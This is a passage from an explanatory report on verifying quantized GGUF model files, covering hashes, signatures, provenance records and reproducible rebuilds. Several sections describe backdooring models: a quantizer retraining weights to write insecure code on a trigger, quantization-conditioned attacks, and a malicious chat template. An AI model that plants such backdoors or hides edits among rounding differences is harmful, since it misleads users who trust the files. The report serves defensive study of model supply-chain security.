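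All of these defences also need the full-precision weights. Someone who downloads a finished GGUF file can't add noise to the original or change how it was rounded, so whoever quantizes the model has to apply the defence. This conflicts with efforts to make quantization checkable. As Liu and Tsai point out, a file made with EFRAP or QuantGuard differs from the standard result, so someone who rebuilds it in the usual way will get different bytes.

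## What do hashes and signatures prove about a quantized model?

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, and a valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file. Neither proves that a GGUF file is a faithful quantization of the model named on its card, because neither check involves the original weights. Both can reveal that someone swapped the file between the quantizer and the user, but users still have to trust the quantizer just as much.

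### What a matching hash shows

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, normally written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Comparing the hashes of two 5 GB files is therefore as good as comparing the files themselves.

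Hugging Face lists a hash for each model file. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes the command `hf cache verify`, which hashes the files on a user's disk and compares the results with the listed hashes. Ollama's digest check after each download works the same way.

The weakness of a hash check is that the expected hash comes from the same place as the file. If an attacker takes over a quantizer's account and uploads an altered model, the hub lists the altered model's hash, and every download matches it.

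A mismatch can be misleading too. Suppose someone saved the first Mir2k model to a folder on 23 November, before the attacker changed its chat template, and ran `hf cache verify` on the 27th. By default, the command checks files against the repository's current version, so it would have reported a mismatch. Downloading the file again, the obvious remedy, would have brought in the malicious template.

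Hashes are more useful when the expected value comes from a separate source, such as Düzgün's published hashes or a company's own record of a file it has reviewed. In both cases, someone has already examined one copy, and their findings apply to any other copy with the same hash.

### Hashing only the weights

Packagers often correct a chat template after uploading a model, which changes the hash of the whole file. Users can't tell from the new hash whether the weights changed too. Since July 2024, llama.cpp has included a tool for checking this, *gguf-hash* (mofosyne, 2024). It hashes each tensor separately and all the tensors together, and ignores the metadata. If the combined hash has changed, the separate hashes show which tensors are different.

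| Change to the file | Hash of the whole file | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| One altered weight | Different | Different |
| Corrected chat template | Different | Same |
| Malicious chat template | Different | Same |
| Altered tokenizer | Different | Same |
| Program attached to the end | Different | Same |

The tool therefore misses both halves of the Mir2k attack. It is meant to show that the weights stayed the same when something else changed, so a match doesn't show that the model is safe. The tensor hashes need a separate comparison of the template alongside them.

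Security also depends on which hash is used. According to llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, the default is xxh64, a fast 64-bit hash meant for the project's maintainers, and SHA-256 is recommended for security. With any 64-bit hash, someone who tries about $2^{32}$ (four billion) variants of a file has a good chance of finding two with the same hash. A dishonest quantizer could then give reviewers a harmless version and everyone else a harmful one. SHA-256 would require about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is infeasible. When the tool checks a file against a saved list, it uses the strongest hash on the list, so a file checked against a list made with the default settings is checked only with xxh64.

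### What a signature adds

To sign a file, the publisher feeds its hash and a private key into a signing program. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that someone used the private key to sign that exact file. A thief who has only the publisher's password for the hub can replace the file but can't sign the replacement with that key.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the group's signing software in April 2025, and the format followed in June as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. The signing program lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, then signs the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It puts the list and signature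 in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

A signature on a GGUF file covers everything in it, including the template and any bytes after the last tensor. If the quantizer signs the whole repository, the signature also covers the separate `template`, `system` and `params` files, which can override what the GGUF file contains.

OMS lets the publisher choose which kind of key to use. A bare key or a self-signed certificate shows only that the same key signed two files, so the user has to find out elsewhere whose key it is. A company can use certificates from its own internal system. The developers recommend Sigstore, a free signing service that ties each signature to an online identity.

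Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how publishers sign models. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that names the account and lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, which lets people verify the signature years after the certificate expires. The log also lets a company notice if an insider signs a model in its name without permission.

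To verify the model, a user has to enter the identity they expect the signer to have. That is easy if they already know the publisher's address, but if they copy the address from an impostor's model card, the impostor's signature will pass.

Maruseac and colleagues want developers to sign a model during training and users to check the signature at every later step, including when one model serves as the input for another. Google (2025) notes that the signature's guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. The guarantee does not cover a community GGUF file, because quantization produces a new file that the provider never signed. A careful quantizer can check the provider's signature before starting, but the user still has to trust both the quantizer and the quantizer's computer.

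### A dishonest quantizer who signs everything

Suppose Qwen had signed the full-precision weights of Qwen3-8B. A dishonest quantizer downloads them, retrains the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, and quantizes the result to Q4_K_M. They list Qwen3-8B as the parent model in the metadata, sign the file through Sigstore with their own account, and upload it. A cautious user then runs every available check.

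| Check | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's signature | Qwen's full-precision files | Valid |
| Quantizer's signature | The altered GGUF file | Valid |
| Entry in Sigstore's log | The quantizer's signature | Present |
| Hub's SHA-256 hash | The altered GGUF file | Matches |

All four results are correct. Qwen's files are intact, and the GGUF file is exactly what the quantizer meant to publish. But none of the checks compares the GGUF file with Qwen's weights. Liu and Tsai similarly note that a cheating quantizer can put a valid signature on a backdoored quantized model.

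The signature has some value if someone later discovers the backdoor, because the quantizer can't easily claim that a thief swapped the file, and others can look for more models signed by the same account. That should worry a quantizer with a reputation to lose, but probably not whoever opened the Mir2k account in November and filled it with malware within days.

Signatures are better than hashes at exposing impostors. If bartowski signed every file with a key kept off the hub, a stolen hub password wouldn't be enough to publish a convincing replacement, and a lookalike account such as "bart0wski" couldn't produce bartowski's signature. But users would have to check the signatures and treat a missing one as a warning.

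### What Hugging Face signs

Sources conflict on whether Hugging Face signs uploaded models with Sigstore. Issue 4021, a feature request for Hugging Face's huggingface_hub library, is based on the premise that it does, but Hugging Face's own documentation does not support this. The menu of security features on its *Malware Scanning* page includes several scanners and a way to sign commits, but no model signing. Sigstore's announcement mentions Hugging Face only as a hub that could add model signing.

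A commit is a recorded set of changes to a repository. Git, the system that stores commits, controls who may upload them but doesn't check the author's name, so a user could submit a commit under someone else's name. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how to prevent this with GPG, a signing program. The user signs the commit on their own computer and uploads their public key to the hub, which then shows a "Verified" badge. A commit with a signature the hub can't verify gets an "Unverified" badge, and an unsigned commit gets none. For a large model file, the commit contains the file's SHA-256 hash, so the signature indirectly covers the weights.

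The badge is common, and it probably doesn't mean that the uploader set up a key. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for one repository shows it beside an 8-bit GGUF version of Qwen2.5-7B that an individual user uploaded with huggingface_hub. The *Commit History* of another repository shows badges on all the commits made with that library and none on an early commit titled "track gguf files". Most likely, the hub itself signs commits made through its library, in which case the badge shows only that somebody was logged in to the account.

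Outsiders can't easily check signatures themselves. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked where to find other people's public keys and was told that the hub had no such feature. Git's verification command therefore gives different results from the website. Someone who sees "Verified" next to a third party's copy of a Qwen model could also easily assume that Qwen or Hugging Face had checked the model.

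In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced a different kind of assurance by letting automated jobs on services such as GitHub upload models without a stored password (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, a repository's owner specifies which project, branch and workflow may upload. Hugging Face then verifies the job's identity and issues a token that works only for that repository and expires after an hour.

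This makes stolen passwords less dangerous. It could also help someone investigating a model, because anyone can read the commands in a quantizer's workflow if it is public. But the hub doesn't check what those commands do. PyPI's *Security model* warns that the equivalent scheme for Python packages doesn't guarantee that the code is safe or that its authors are trustworthy.

Hugging Face does use Sigstore's tools in one place. According to its *Dell Enterprise Hub supply chain security*, it signs the software containers that Dell's customers use to run models. For the model files, the same page mentions only scans.

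### Records of where a file came from

A provenance record describes what a file was made from, by whom and how. The simplest is the set of optional origin fields in the GGUF metadata. Of the 198 popular files that Liu and Tsai examined, 62 also contained details of the imatrix. The quantization tool adds these details automatically unless the quantizer turns this off. GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp version or how it was compiled. The `general.quantization_version` field gives the version of the storage format, not of llama.cpp.

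Hugging Face sorts its models by the base model that each uploader declares. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for May 2026 describes a switch that hides every fine-tuned or quantized model and shows only the originals. This makes browsing easier, but it also puts uploaders' unverified claims into the hub's official record of how models are related.

Other formats come from the wider software industry. CycloneDX ML-BOM is a bill of materials that lists the components that went into a model. SLSA is a framework for recording how software was built. Its records have general-purpose fields for inputs and build settings, which a quantizer could use to record an imatrix and compiler options, but SLSA doesn't require them to.

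Of these proposals, only *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) was written with quantization in mind. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply the IETF's approval. This version expired on 2 October 2026.

The draft describes a chain of signed records running from the training data to each answer a model gives. The record for quantization includes the hash and signature of the original weights, the quantization type, the hash of the quantized file, and the name, version and hash of the tool. It also includes the largest rounding error and the mean squared error for each tensor.

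| Record | Original weights | Imatrix | How the tool was compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF metadata | Name and address, optional | Some details, optional | No field |
| OMS signature | Only if in the signed folder | Only if in the signed folder | Not recorded |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Listed in the model's lineage | Not required | Not required |
| SLSA | Possible, not required | Possible, not required | Possible, not required |
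| Sharif's draft | Hash and signature | No field | Hash of the finished program only |

Liu and Tsai object that none of these specifications requires a record of the exact imatrix. An OMS signature might cover an imatrix that happens to be in the same folder, but it doesn't show which GGUF file the quantizer made with it. Similarly, a hash of the quantization tool identifies the program to someone who already has a copy, but doesn't contain the information needed to build an equivalent one for a different kind of processor. Liu and Tsai propose a signed list of all the inputs, detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the quantization.

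Sharif's draft also has no separate entry for the chat template. The hash of the quantized file covers the template's bytes, so nobody could change them afterwards without changing the hash, but nothing shows whether they match the provider's version.

The draft's error figures could help detect tampering, because a retrained tensor would usually differ from the original by more than rounding alone would explain. The draft recommends rejecting a model whose errors exceed a set limit, but leaves the limits to whoever writes the software. It also doesn't require anyone to recalculate the errors from the two sets of weights, so a dishonest quantizer could report smaller ones. The draft's nine-step procedure for verifying a full chain doesn't mention the quantization record.

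The draft's own example shows why this matters. It gives one tensor a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. If no error exceeds 0.0012, the mean squared error can be at most

$$0.0012^2 = 0.00000144$$

so the stated value is about twenty times too large to be possible. These are presumably placeholder numbers. But if somebody signed that record, the signature would be perfectly valid.

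### The "verified quantization" badge

Issue 4021 proposes that Hugging Face use such records. A quantizer would upload a signed statement giving the hash of the source model, the tool and the quantization type. The hub would verify the chain of signatures and display a badge marking the model as either a verified quantization of its source or unverified, so users would only have to check the badge.

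The request cites *Mind the Gap* to justify this. In that paper's attack, the attacker prepares the original model, which is then quantized without tampering. The request instead describes an attack carried out during quantization of a clean original, and Sharif's draft cites the same figure, 88.7%, as a success rate for poisoning quantized models.

An honest quantizer who converted the prepared Llama model could fill in every field truthfully. The source hash would match the attacker's published weights, the tool would be an ordinary copy of llama.cpp, and the rounding errors would be normal for Q4_K_M. The hub would award the badge to a model that mostly writes insecure code, and the badge might lead users to trust the model more.

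The badge would make more sense as a defense against a dishonest quantizer, but the proposed check wouldn't stop one either. The quantizer could take the hash of Qwen's real weights, add the hash of their own altered file and sign the two together. Every signature and hash would check out, but the claim that the file is a faithful quantization of Qwen's weights would be false. Testing that claim requires comparing the weights or repeating the quantization. Hugging Face is well placed to do so, since it often stores both the original and the GGUF file, but the request doesn't include this step.

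A badge based on signed statements would still separate models with a stated source from those with none, and checking the stated hashes could reveal any that match nothing on the hub. The statements would also record what quantizers say they did, which would make cheating easier to prove later. "Source declared" would be a more accurate label than "verified" until somebody checks the quantization itself.

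### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. The website marks these models with a badge, and users can verify the signatures themselves. One model pictured with the badge is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature proves that NVIDIA published that copy, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA copied Meta's model correctly.

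To verify a model, a user installs a tool, downloads the model and its signature, downloads NVIDIA's certificate from the company's catalogue service, and runs the check. An attacker who had taken over that service could supply a matching model, signature and certificate, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has tried a simpler approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model automatically as its owner uploads it, using the owner's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to learn anything new or keep a key safe. But a thief who logs in to the account can also get valid signatures. Sigstore's log would record them, but the owner would have to monitor the log to notice. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted OMS, yet calls the work there an experiment.

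*Signing ML artifacts*, a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, describes signed records of how a model was made as something OpenSSF aims to support in future releases of its software.

Most people don't get GGUF files from NGC or Kaggle. On Hugging Face, a quantizer can sign a model with OpenSSF's tool and upload the signature alongside it, but nobody seems to have counted how many do. The user would still have to find the signature, install the tool and run the check before opening the model. Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio load unsigned files as readily as signed ones.

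## Can anyone rebuild a quantized file and get the same bytes?

Anyone who has the original weights can in many cases repeat the quantization and get the same bytes, but they need details that quantizers rarely publish. If the hash of the rebuilt file matches that of the published GGUF file, the published file is what the tool produces from those weights, which no signature can prove. Liu and Tsai tried this on eight files by the quantizer bartowski and eventually rebuilt the weights of seven exactly. The model card had enough information for only one of them.

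### How Debian checks its packages

Debian, a version of the Linux operating system made largely by volunteers, distributes programs compiled from public source code. Hardly anyone can read a compiled program, so an attacker who controls the computer that compiles it could insert malicious code unnoticed. Debian's users have to trust that computer, much as people who download GGUF files have to trust the quantizer's.

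Reproducible builds reduce the need for this trust. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. Strangers can then compile the source themselves and compare hashes. As OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes, several of them can agree on the correct result, and any package that differs is suspect.

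Getting identical bytes takes work. *Lila* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring reproducibility, lists embedded timestamps, inconsistent compilers and differences between file systems among the usual obstacles. Debian's llama.cpp package had a typical problem. In January 2026, Reinholdtsen reported in *Bug#1113813* (2026) that a manual page in the package still differed between test builds after an earlier repair. The differing text described the option for the number of processor threads, and presumably included a default taken from the computer that compiled the package. Kastner (2026) replied that the first repair had missed this page because the tool it documents handled its options separately, and promised to fix it in the next upload.

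According to Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment*, developers can keep the environment from affecting the result, for instance by leaving the thread count out of the manual, or they can record the environment so that others can recreate it. Debian records it in small text files that it usually signs. People who compare packages can also ignore such differences when they know them to be harmless. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a study of Python packages, discusses this approach. It suits timestamps well because they don't affect what a program does.

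After years of such repairs, over 96% of the packages in one Debian release were reproducible, according to test results cited by Liu and Tsai. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project "must ship reproducible packages." Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail the reproducibility test and existing ones that used to pass but no longer do. A public service, reproduce.debian.net, independently rebuilds the official packages (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

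### What someone needs to repeat a quantization

For a GGUF file, the full-precision weights serve as the source code and the quantization tool serves as the compiler. Liu and Tsai divide the inputs into five groups.

| Input | What it includes | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision weights | The 16-bit GGUF file that the quantizer started from | Often public |
| Recipe | The quantization type of each tensor | In the finished file's tensor table |
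| Importance matrix | Statistics on which weights matter most | Only from the quantizer, if they used one |
| Non-weight parts | Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | In the finished file |
| Build environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and compiler settings | Almost nowhere |

A name such as Q4_K_M doesn't show whether the quantizer used a custom recipe, but the finished file lists the type of every tensor, and a rebuilder can copy that list. *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* describes a program that does much the same for people who want to use someone else's recipe on their own model.

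Taking the recipe from the file under suspicion carries limited risk, because the recipe determines only how many bits each tensor gets and in what arrangement. A dishonest quantizer could use it to make the model worse by giving important tensors too few bits, but couldn't use it to insert weights of their choosing.

Large quantizers increasingly depart from the presets. Unsloth uses its own method to decide how to quantize each layer, and publishes its importance matrix. For Qwen3.8-27B, it also removed a module from the smallest files to save about 500 MB. Anyone who rebuilt one of these files without removing the module would get different bytes, even if every other setting was right.

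### Why none of 198 popular repositories passed

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198. From each they chose one file, preferably the Q4_K_M version, and asked four questions about it:

- Can a stranger get the full-precision weights?
- Is there a record of the quantization tool and its version?
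- If the quantizer used an importance matrix, can a stranger get it?
- Is there a record of any part of the build environment?

No repository met all four conditions. For 148 repositories, the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only the record of the tool and its environment was missing. This count is lenient because it treats the source weights as available whenever the base model named by the uploader is public. If the quantized model is a fine-tune of that base, rebuilding from the base would give the wrong weights. Counting only repositories that contain a full-precision GGUF file lowers the number to 111.

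The model cards added little information. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, and eighteen of those came from two publishers who put it in their standard text. Sixty mentioned a platform such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model. The researchers found nothing about how anyone had compiled the tool, except for one card that listed some build settings.

The census measured only what quantizers disclose, so a score of zero doesn't mean that none of the files can be rebuilt. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a file's metadata alone could never satisfy the second and fourth conditions. Even a file that was easy to rebuild would have failed unless its model card supplied the missing details.

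The missing record may not matter for some files. Of the 198, 154 used types with a scale search, whose result can depend on the build environment. Of the other 44, 23 used simpler types such as Q8_0, which usually produce the same bytes on different computers.

A rebuilder who has no record of the build environment can try several likely ones. If one produces a matching SHA-256 hash, that is enough to confirm the rebuilt file is identical, because a chance match is practically impossible. At least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt this way. The true number is probably higher, but finding it would mean downloading and quantizing every available model.

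### What happened when the researchers tried

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files from each of four bartowski repositories: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. Few publishers disclose as much as bartowski did for these four, so the trial shows what is possible in favourable conditions.

The researchers compared the files tensor by tensor because the whole files were unlikely to match. When someone quantizes a model with an importance matrix, the tool writes the matrix's file path into the metadata, and that path will probably differ from one person's computer to another's.

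At first they used only what the cards disclosed, with the tool's standard preset for each type. None of the four Q4_K_M files matched, and the only Q8_0 file that did was from the 7B model. They were missing the recipe and a compiler setting. In the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had kept some tensors at 32 bits and given others 5, 6 or 8 bits where the preset would have used fewer. The compiler setting determines whether the program may combine a multiplication and an addition into a single operation.

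The results for the smallest model's Q4_K_M file, which has 335 tensors, show the effect of each. The researchers used an Apple computer with an ARM processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs.

| Computer and setting | Matching tensors, card only | Matching tensors, with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ARM, default setting | 140 | 193 |
| ARM, combining turned off | 260 | 335 |
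| x86, either setting | 260 | 335 |

Rebuilding on the x86 computer required only the recipe, because the default build didn't combine the operations. With the recipe, seven of the eight files matched on x86. Five matched on ARM with combining turned off.

The two extra failures on ARM were harmless. Both were Q8_0 files in which one tensor had all-zero blocks. To calculate the codes for such a block, the tool divides zero by a scale of zero, and the two processors turn the meaningless result into different numbers. When the model runs, those codes are multiplied by zero, so the difference has no effect. Ignoring differences in these blocks is still risky, because Düzgün has shown that anybody can hide data there. It would be safer for the tool to write the same codes every time, as Liu and Tsai suggest, or for quantizers to record the processor type.

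The recipe made an even clearer difference across bartowski's other files for the smallest model, 23 quantization types in all. The researchers reproduced none of them from the type name alone, but reproduced every one on x86 with the recipes. The recipe also worked for a model from another provider, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. Its Q4_K_M file matched in 263 of 363 tensors from the card alone and in all 363 with the recipe, while they reproduced its Q8_0 file from the card alone.

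These results are encouraging, but all the files came from one publisher, whose practices happen to suit rebuilding. The results can't show how often a rebuild would succeed for the other publishers in the census, some of whom use modified tools.

The eighth file, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, never matched. Its quantizer, bartowski, had used an older llama.cpp release, b3772, whose build instructions let the compiler use every feature of the processor it was running on. The result could therefore depend on bartowski's processor model. The researchers tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. Most of the other configurations reproduced 141, which are probably the small tensors that the tool copies without quantizing, since a model of this design has 141 of them.

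An even smaller model from the same release, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was just as hard to reproduce. Four rebuilds on the two computers produced three different files, none of which matched bartowski's. Each of these files was a legitimate quantization of the same weights with the same importance matrix.

### How one arithmetic operation changes the file

Liu and Tsai ran 16 configurations ten times each, and each configuration produced the same file every time, so the quantization tool doesn't behave randomly. The differences arise when different compilers turn the same source code into slightly different arithmetic.

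Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Imagine one that keeps three significant digits and has to calculate

$$1.23 \times 1.23 + 0.004$$

If it rounds after each step, it multiplies to get 1.5129 and rounds to 1.51. Adding 0.004 gives 1.514, which it again rounds to 1.51. Many modern processors can do both steps in one operation, called a fused multiply-add, and round only at the end. The exact sum is 1.5169, which rounds to 1.52. The fused result is more accurate, but the two computers get different answers.

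This can change the result of the scale search, which keeps the scale with the smallest error. Suppose the best scale so far is 0.050, with an error of 1.52, and the calculation above gives the error for a scale of 0.049. Without fusing, the new error is 1.51, so the tool switches to 0.049. With fusing, the new error is 1.52, which ties with the old one, so the tool keeps 0.050.

The choice of scale then affects the codes, so a difference in the last digit of one calculation can change a weight in the file. In the earlier four-weight example, the third weight was 0.42 above the minimum. With a scale of 0.050, that is 8.4 steps, which the tool stores as 8. With a scale of 0.049, it is about 8.6 steps, which the tool stores as 9.

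Real programs keep about seven digits, so this happens only when two candidates are almost equally good. But a model has millions of blocks, and one changed byte changes the hash. In a Q4_K_M file of the 1.5-billion-weight model, about one byte in 830 differed among the blocks' scales and minimums, and about one in 2,900 among the codes. The metadata were identical. Across models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, the share of differing bytes rose with size.

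The two computers produced different results because of their default settings. In recent llama.cpp releases, an ordinary x86 build of the quantization code is meant to work even on old processors that lack the fused operation. ARM processors have it, and the Clang compiler uses it wherever it can by default. In *FP contraction (FMA) on by default*, a discussion among compiler developers, one participant objected that this default makes simple expressions return unexpected values and argued that programmers should have to opt in to the fused operation.

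Debian's method of ignoring harmless differences doesn't work for GGUF files. A comparison tool can blank out a timestamp in both copies of a program because the timestamp has no effect on the program, but the bytes that differ in a GGUF file are the model's weights, which are also what an attacker would change.

### One compiler flag

The remedy is to compile the tool's quantization code with `-ffp-contract=off`, which disables the fused operation. Liu and Tsai tested this on Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M, Q8_0 and IQ4_XS, an I-quant. All four came out the same on both computers with the flag, whereas only Q8_0, which has no scale search, did with default settings.

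Turning off the more accurate operation could in theory make the quantized model worse. The researchers compared two Q4_K_M versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model and measured a perplexity of 10.744 with the default build and 10.750 with the flag. This 0.06% increase may well be chance, since the standard error of the difference was 0.005. They tested only one model, one quantization type and one sample text, but a large effect elsewhere would be surprising because the flag only changes how near-ties are resolved.

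The researchers credit the developer theadamdanielsson with finding both the problem and the fix. In July 2026, theadamdanielsson submitted pull request 25353 to add the flag to llama.cpp. By September, the maintainers had neither accepted nor rejected it, and the default build still allowed the fused operation.

The same developer maintains ggufpacker, a program that stores a set of quantized files as the inputs and instructions needed to rebuild them. It rebuilds the files on different computers and publishes a record when the bytes match. According to the project, they match for files made with the flag. Among older files, Q8_0 files can still be rebuilt exactly, but most k-quants need a stored correction to turn the rebuilt file into the published one. ggufpacker rightly does not certify files that need a correction, because the correction could also contain an attacker's changes.

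If llama.cpp adopts the flag, new files will become much easier to rebuild. Many recent files may already be reproducible, because ordinary x86 builds don't use the fused operation. An older file made on an unknown computer will stay as hard to rebuild as Qwen2.5-7B was, unless the person who quantized it makes it again.

### The steps before quantization

In all these rebuilds, the researchers used bartowski's own full-precision GGUF file and importance matrix. A dishonest quantizer could have altered either one before quantizing, so a thorough check would recreate both from the provider's files.

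Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild one full-precision file, bartowski's 16-bit version of Qwen's 1.5-billion-weight model, and got the same bytes both times. They downloaded Qwen's original weights and ran the conversion script from the release named on the card, using a different computer from bartowski's. A newer version of the script produced the same weights but different metadata.

Unfortunately, they tested the conversion only for this model, and its quantized file was one of those they couldn't reproduce. For the seven files that did match, they confirmed the last step but not the conversion before it. No file in their study was matched exactly at every step from the provider to the user. Patodiya's rebuilds of files from Ollama's library did start from the original models, but those files had no importance matrix, which would have complicated the rebuild.

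The researchers could not recreate the importance matrix. They took the same sample text that bartowski had linked to, confirmed its hash, and ran the smallest Qwen3.5 model over it with the same llama.cpp release. Their matrix had the right structure, with 186 entries that each covered the right number of tokens. But the importance values weren't identical in any entry, and were typically off by about 0.0055%.

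Rounding is again the likely reason. Each importance value is a sum over many thousands of tokens, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different processors split up these sums differently, and the ARM and x86 computers also produced different values from each other. The compiler flag made no difference on the ARM computer. Since neither computer matched the published values, bartowski probably calculated them in a way the researchers didn't try, perhaps on a graphics card.

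These errors are tiny, but they matter for an exact rebuild. When the researchers used their own matrix in place of bartowski's, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different. A quantizer who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to publish the importance matrix itself, not just the sample text.

### A public system for rebuilding

Few users will rebuild a file themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that a few organisations or volunteers do it for everyone, roughly as Debian's rebuilders do.

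1. The quantizer publishes a signed manifest along with the GGUF file. It identifies the full-precision weights and importance matrix by their hashes, and lists the recipe, the non-weight parts and the build environment.
2. Independent rebuilders download those inputs, repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published file.
3. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or mismatch and adds it to a public log. Nobody can delete entries from the log, so a quantizer who gets caught can't have the report quietly removed.
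4. Before opening the file, a user's software looks up its hash in the log.

Most of this technology already exists. Sigstore runs this kind of log for signatures, and ggufpacker rebuilds the files. The new part is the list of what a manifest must contain, which the researchers based on their own failures. Some of their matches would have been impossible without the recipe, the compiler setting or the importance matrix.

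If everyone who follows the manifest gets the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a dishonest quantizer. Several would still be useful, because any one of them might make mistakes or lie, and the others could repeat the work to settle a dispute. Without the compiler flag, a rebuilder may have to recreate the quantizer's exact environment or accept any of several known results, which takes more work and leaves more room for argument.

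Rebuilding a file takes modest resources for an organisation with fast storage, because llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary processor and needs no graphics card. Hugging Face's GGUF-my-repo service can identify the copy of llama.cpp it runs, so it could presumably write the manifest automatically.

The plan gives quantizers no reason to take part. Debian could block packages that fail, but nobody approves GGUF files before people download them. A hub could rank files with a successful rebuild higher in its search results, which might be enough incentive for publishers who compete for downloads.

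### What an exact match leaves open

A rebuild confirms that the quantizer followed the manifest. It does not show that the inputs in the manifest were safe.

The clearest example is the quantization-conditioned attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated on k-quants. Every rebuilder who follows the manifest will produce the same harmful file, and the log will record these results as matches. Liu and Tsai exclude this attack from their claims and assume that the full-precision weights are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable if the manifest points to weights signed by Qwen or Meta, but much less reasonable if it points to an "uncensored" model from an unknown account.

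The importance matrix has a similar weakness. A manifest fixes which matrix the quantizer used, so they can't switch it later, but nobody has checked what that matrix does. A dishonest quantizer could invent the values instead of measuring them, so that the tool rounds less accurately the weights that matter most to the model's safety training. A rebuilt file would still match the published one. How much damage this could do is unknown. A reviewer could run the stated sample text through the model and compare the resulting values with the published ones, which should differ only slightly if the quantizer was honest.

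The chat template still needs a separate check, because the researchers in the trial copied the non-weight parts from the published file and compared only the tensors. Rebuilding with the provider's template and comparing whole files would reveal an altered template or an attached program, but it would also flag legitimate template fixes.

### When nobody can repeat the work

Some quantizations may never be repeatable. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ usually run on graphics cards, where the order of additions can vary. Calculating an importance matrix may have the same problem. For these cases, Liu and Tsai suggest hardware attestation as a fallback.

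It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to tamper with. The quantizer runs the tool inside it. The processor then uses a key that the quantizer can't read to sign a statement identifying the program, its inputs and the output file. A user checks this signature instead of waiting for somebody to repeat the calculation. The researchers cite *Attestable Builds*, a 2025 paper by Hugenroth and colleagues that applies the same idea to ordinary software.

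The user now has to trust the processor's manufacturer and believe that nobody has found a way to break into the protected part. Somebody also has to examine the quantization tool beforehand, since the statement proves only that an approved program ran on the listed inputs. The signature will be valid even if the program has a flaw or a backdoor. Rebuilding has the advantage that a doubter can use their own computer and their own copy of the tool.

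Liu and Tsai leave the details of attestation to future work. Attestation also can't help with the GGUF files already on the hubs, because the processor has to produce its statement while the quantization is running.

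## If a rebuilt file differs, does that show tampering?

A difference does not by itself show tampering. Different compilers and processors can give two honest people slightly different bytes from the same inputs, so a mismatch proves tampering only if every honest rebuild would have matched. Otherwise, someone must judge whether the differences look like rounding or editing. Liu and Tsai measured both kinds of difference and found that they usually look quite different, but that a dishonest quantizer can still hide many edits among the rounding differences.

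### Honest drift and deliberate edits

Liu and Tsai quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to Q4_K_M twice on the same ARM computer, once with the default build of the tool and once with fused multiply-add turned off. They converted the codes in both files back into weights and measured how much each weight differed between the two. Some tensors contain much larger weights than others, so they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the weights in that tensor.

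The two untampered files differed in 0.22% of their weights, or more than two million. Half of those weights differed by less than 0.014 standard deviations. In Q5_K_M, 0.056% of the weights differed, by a median of 0.0017 standard deviations.

To imitate tampering, the researchers picked random weights and moved each one's code up or down by one. In Q4_K_M, the median change was about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times the median change without tampering.

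The four-weight example shows why. The scale search gave a scale of 0.0501, and the third weight, with the code 8, came back as 0.105. If another honest build used a scale of 0.0500 with the same minimum and code, the weight would move by 8 × 0.0001, or 0.0008. If a dishonest quantizer changes the code to 9, the weight moves by a whole step of 0.0501, about 60 times as far. Codes are whole numbers, so that is the smallest possible edit to the weight's code. An attacker who edits fewer weights still moves each one by at least a step.

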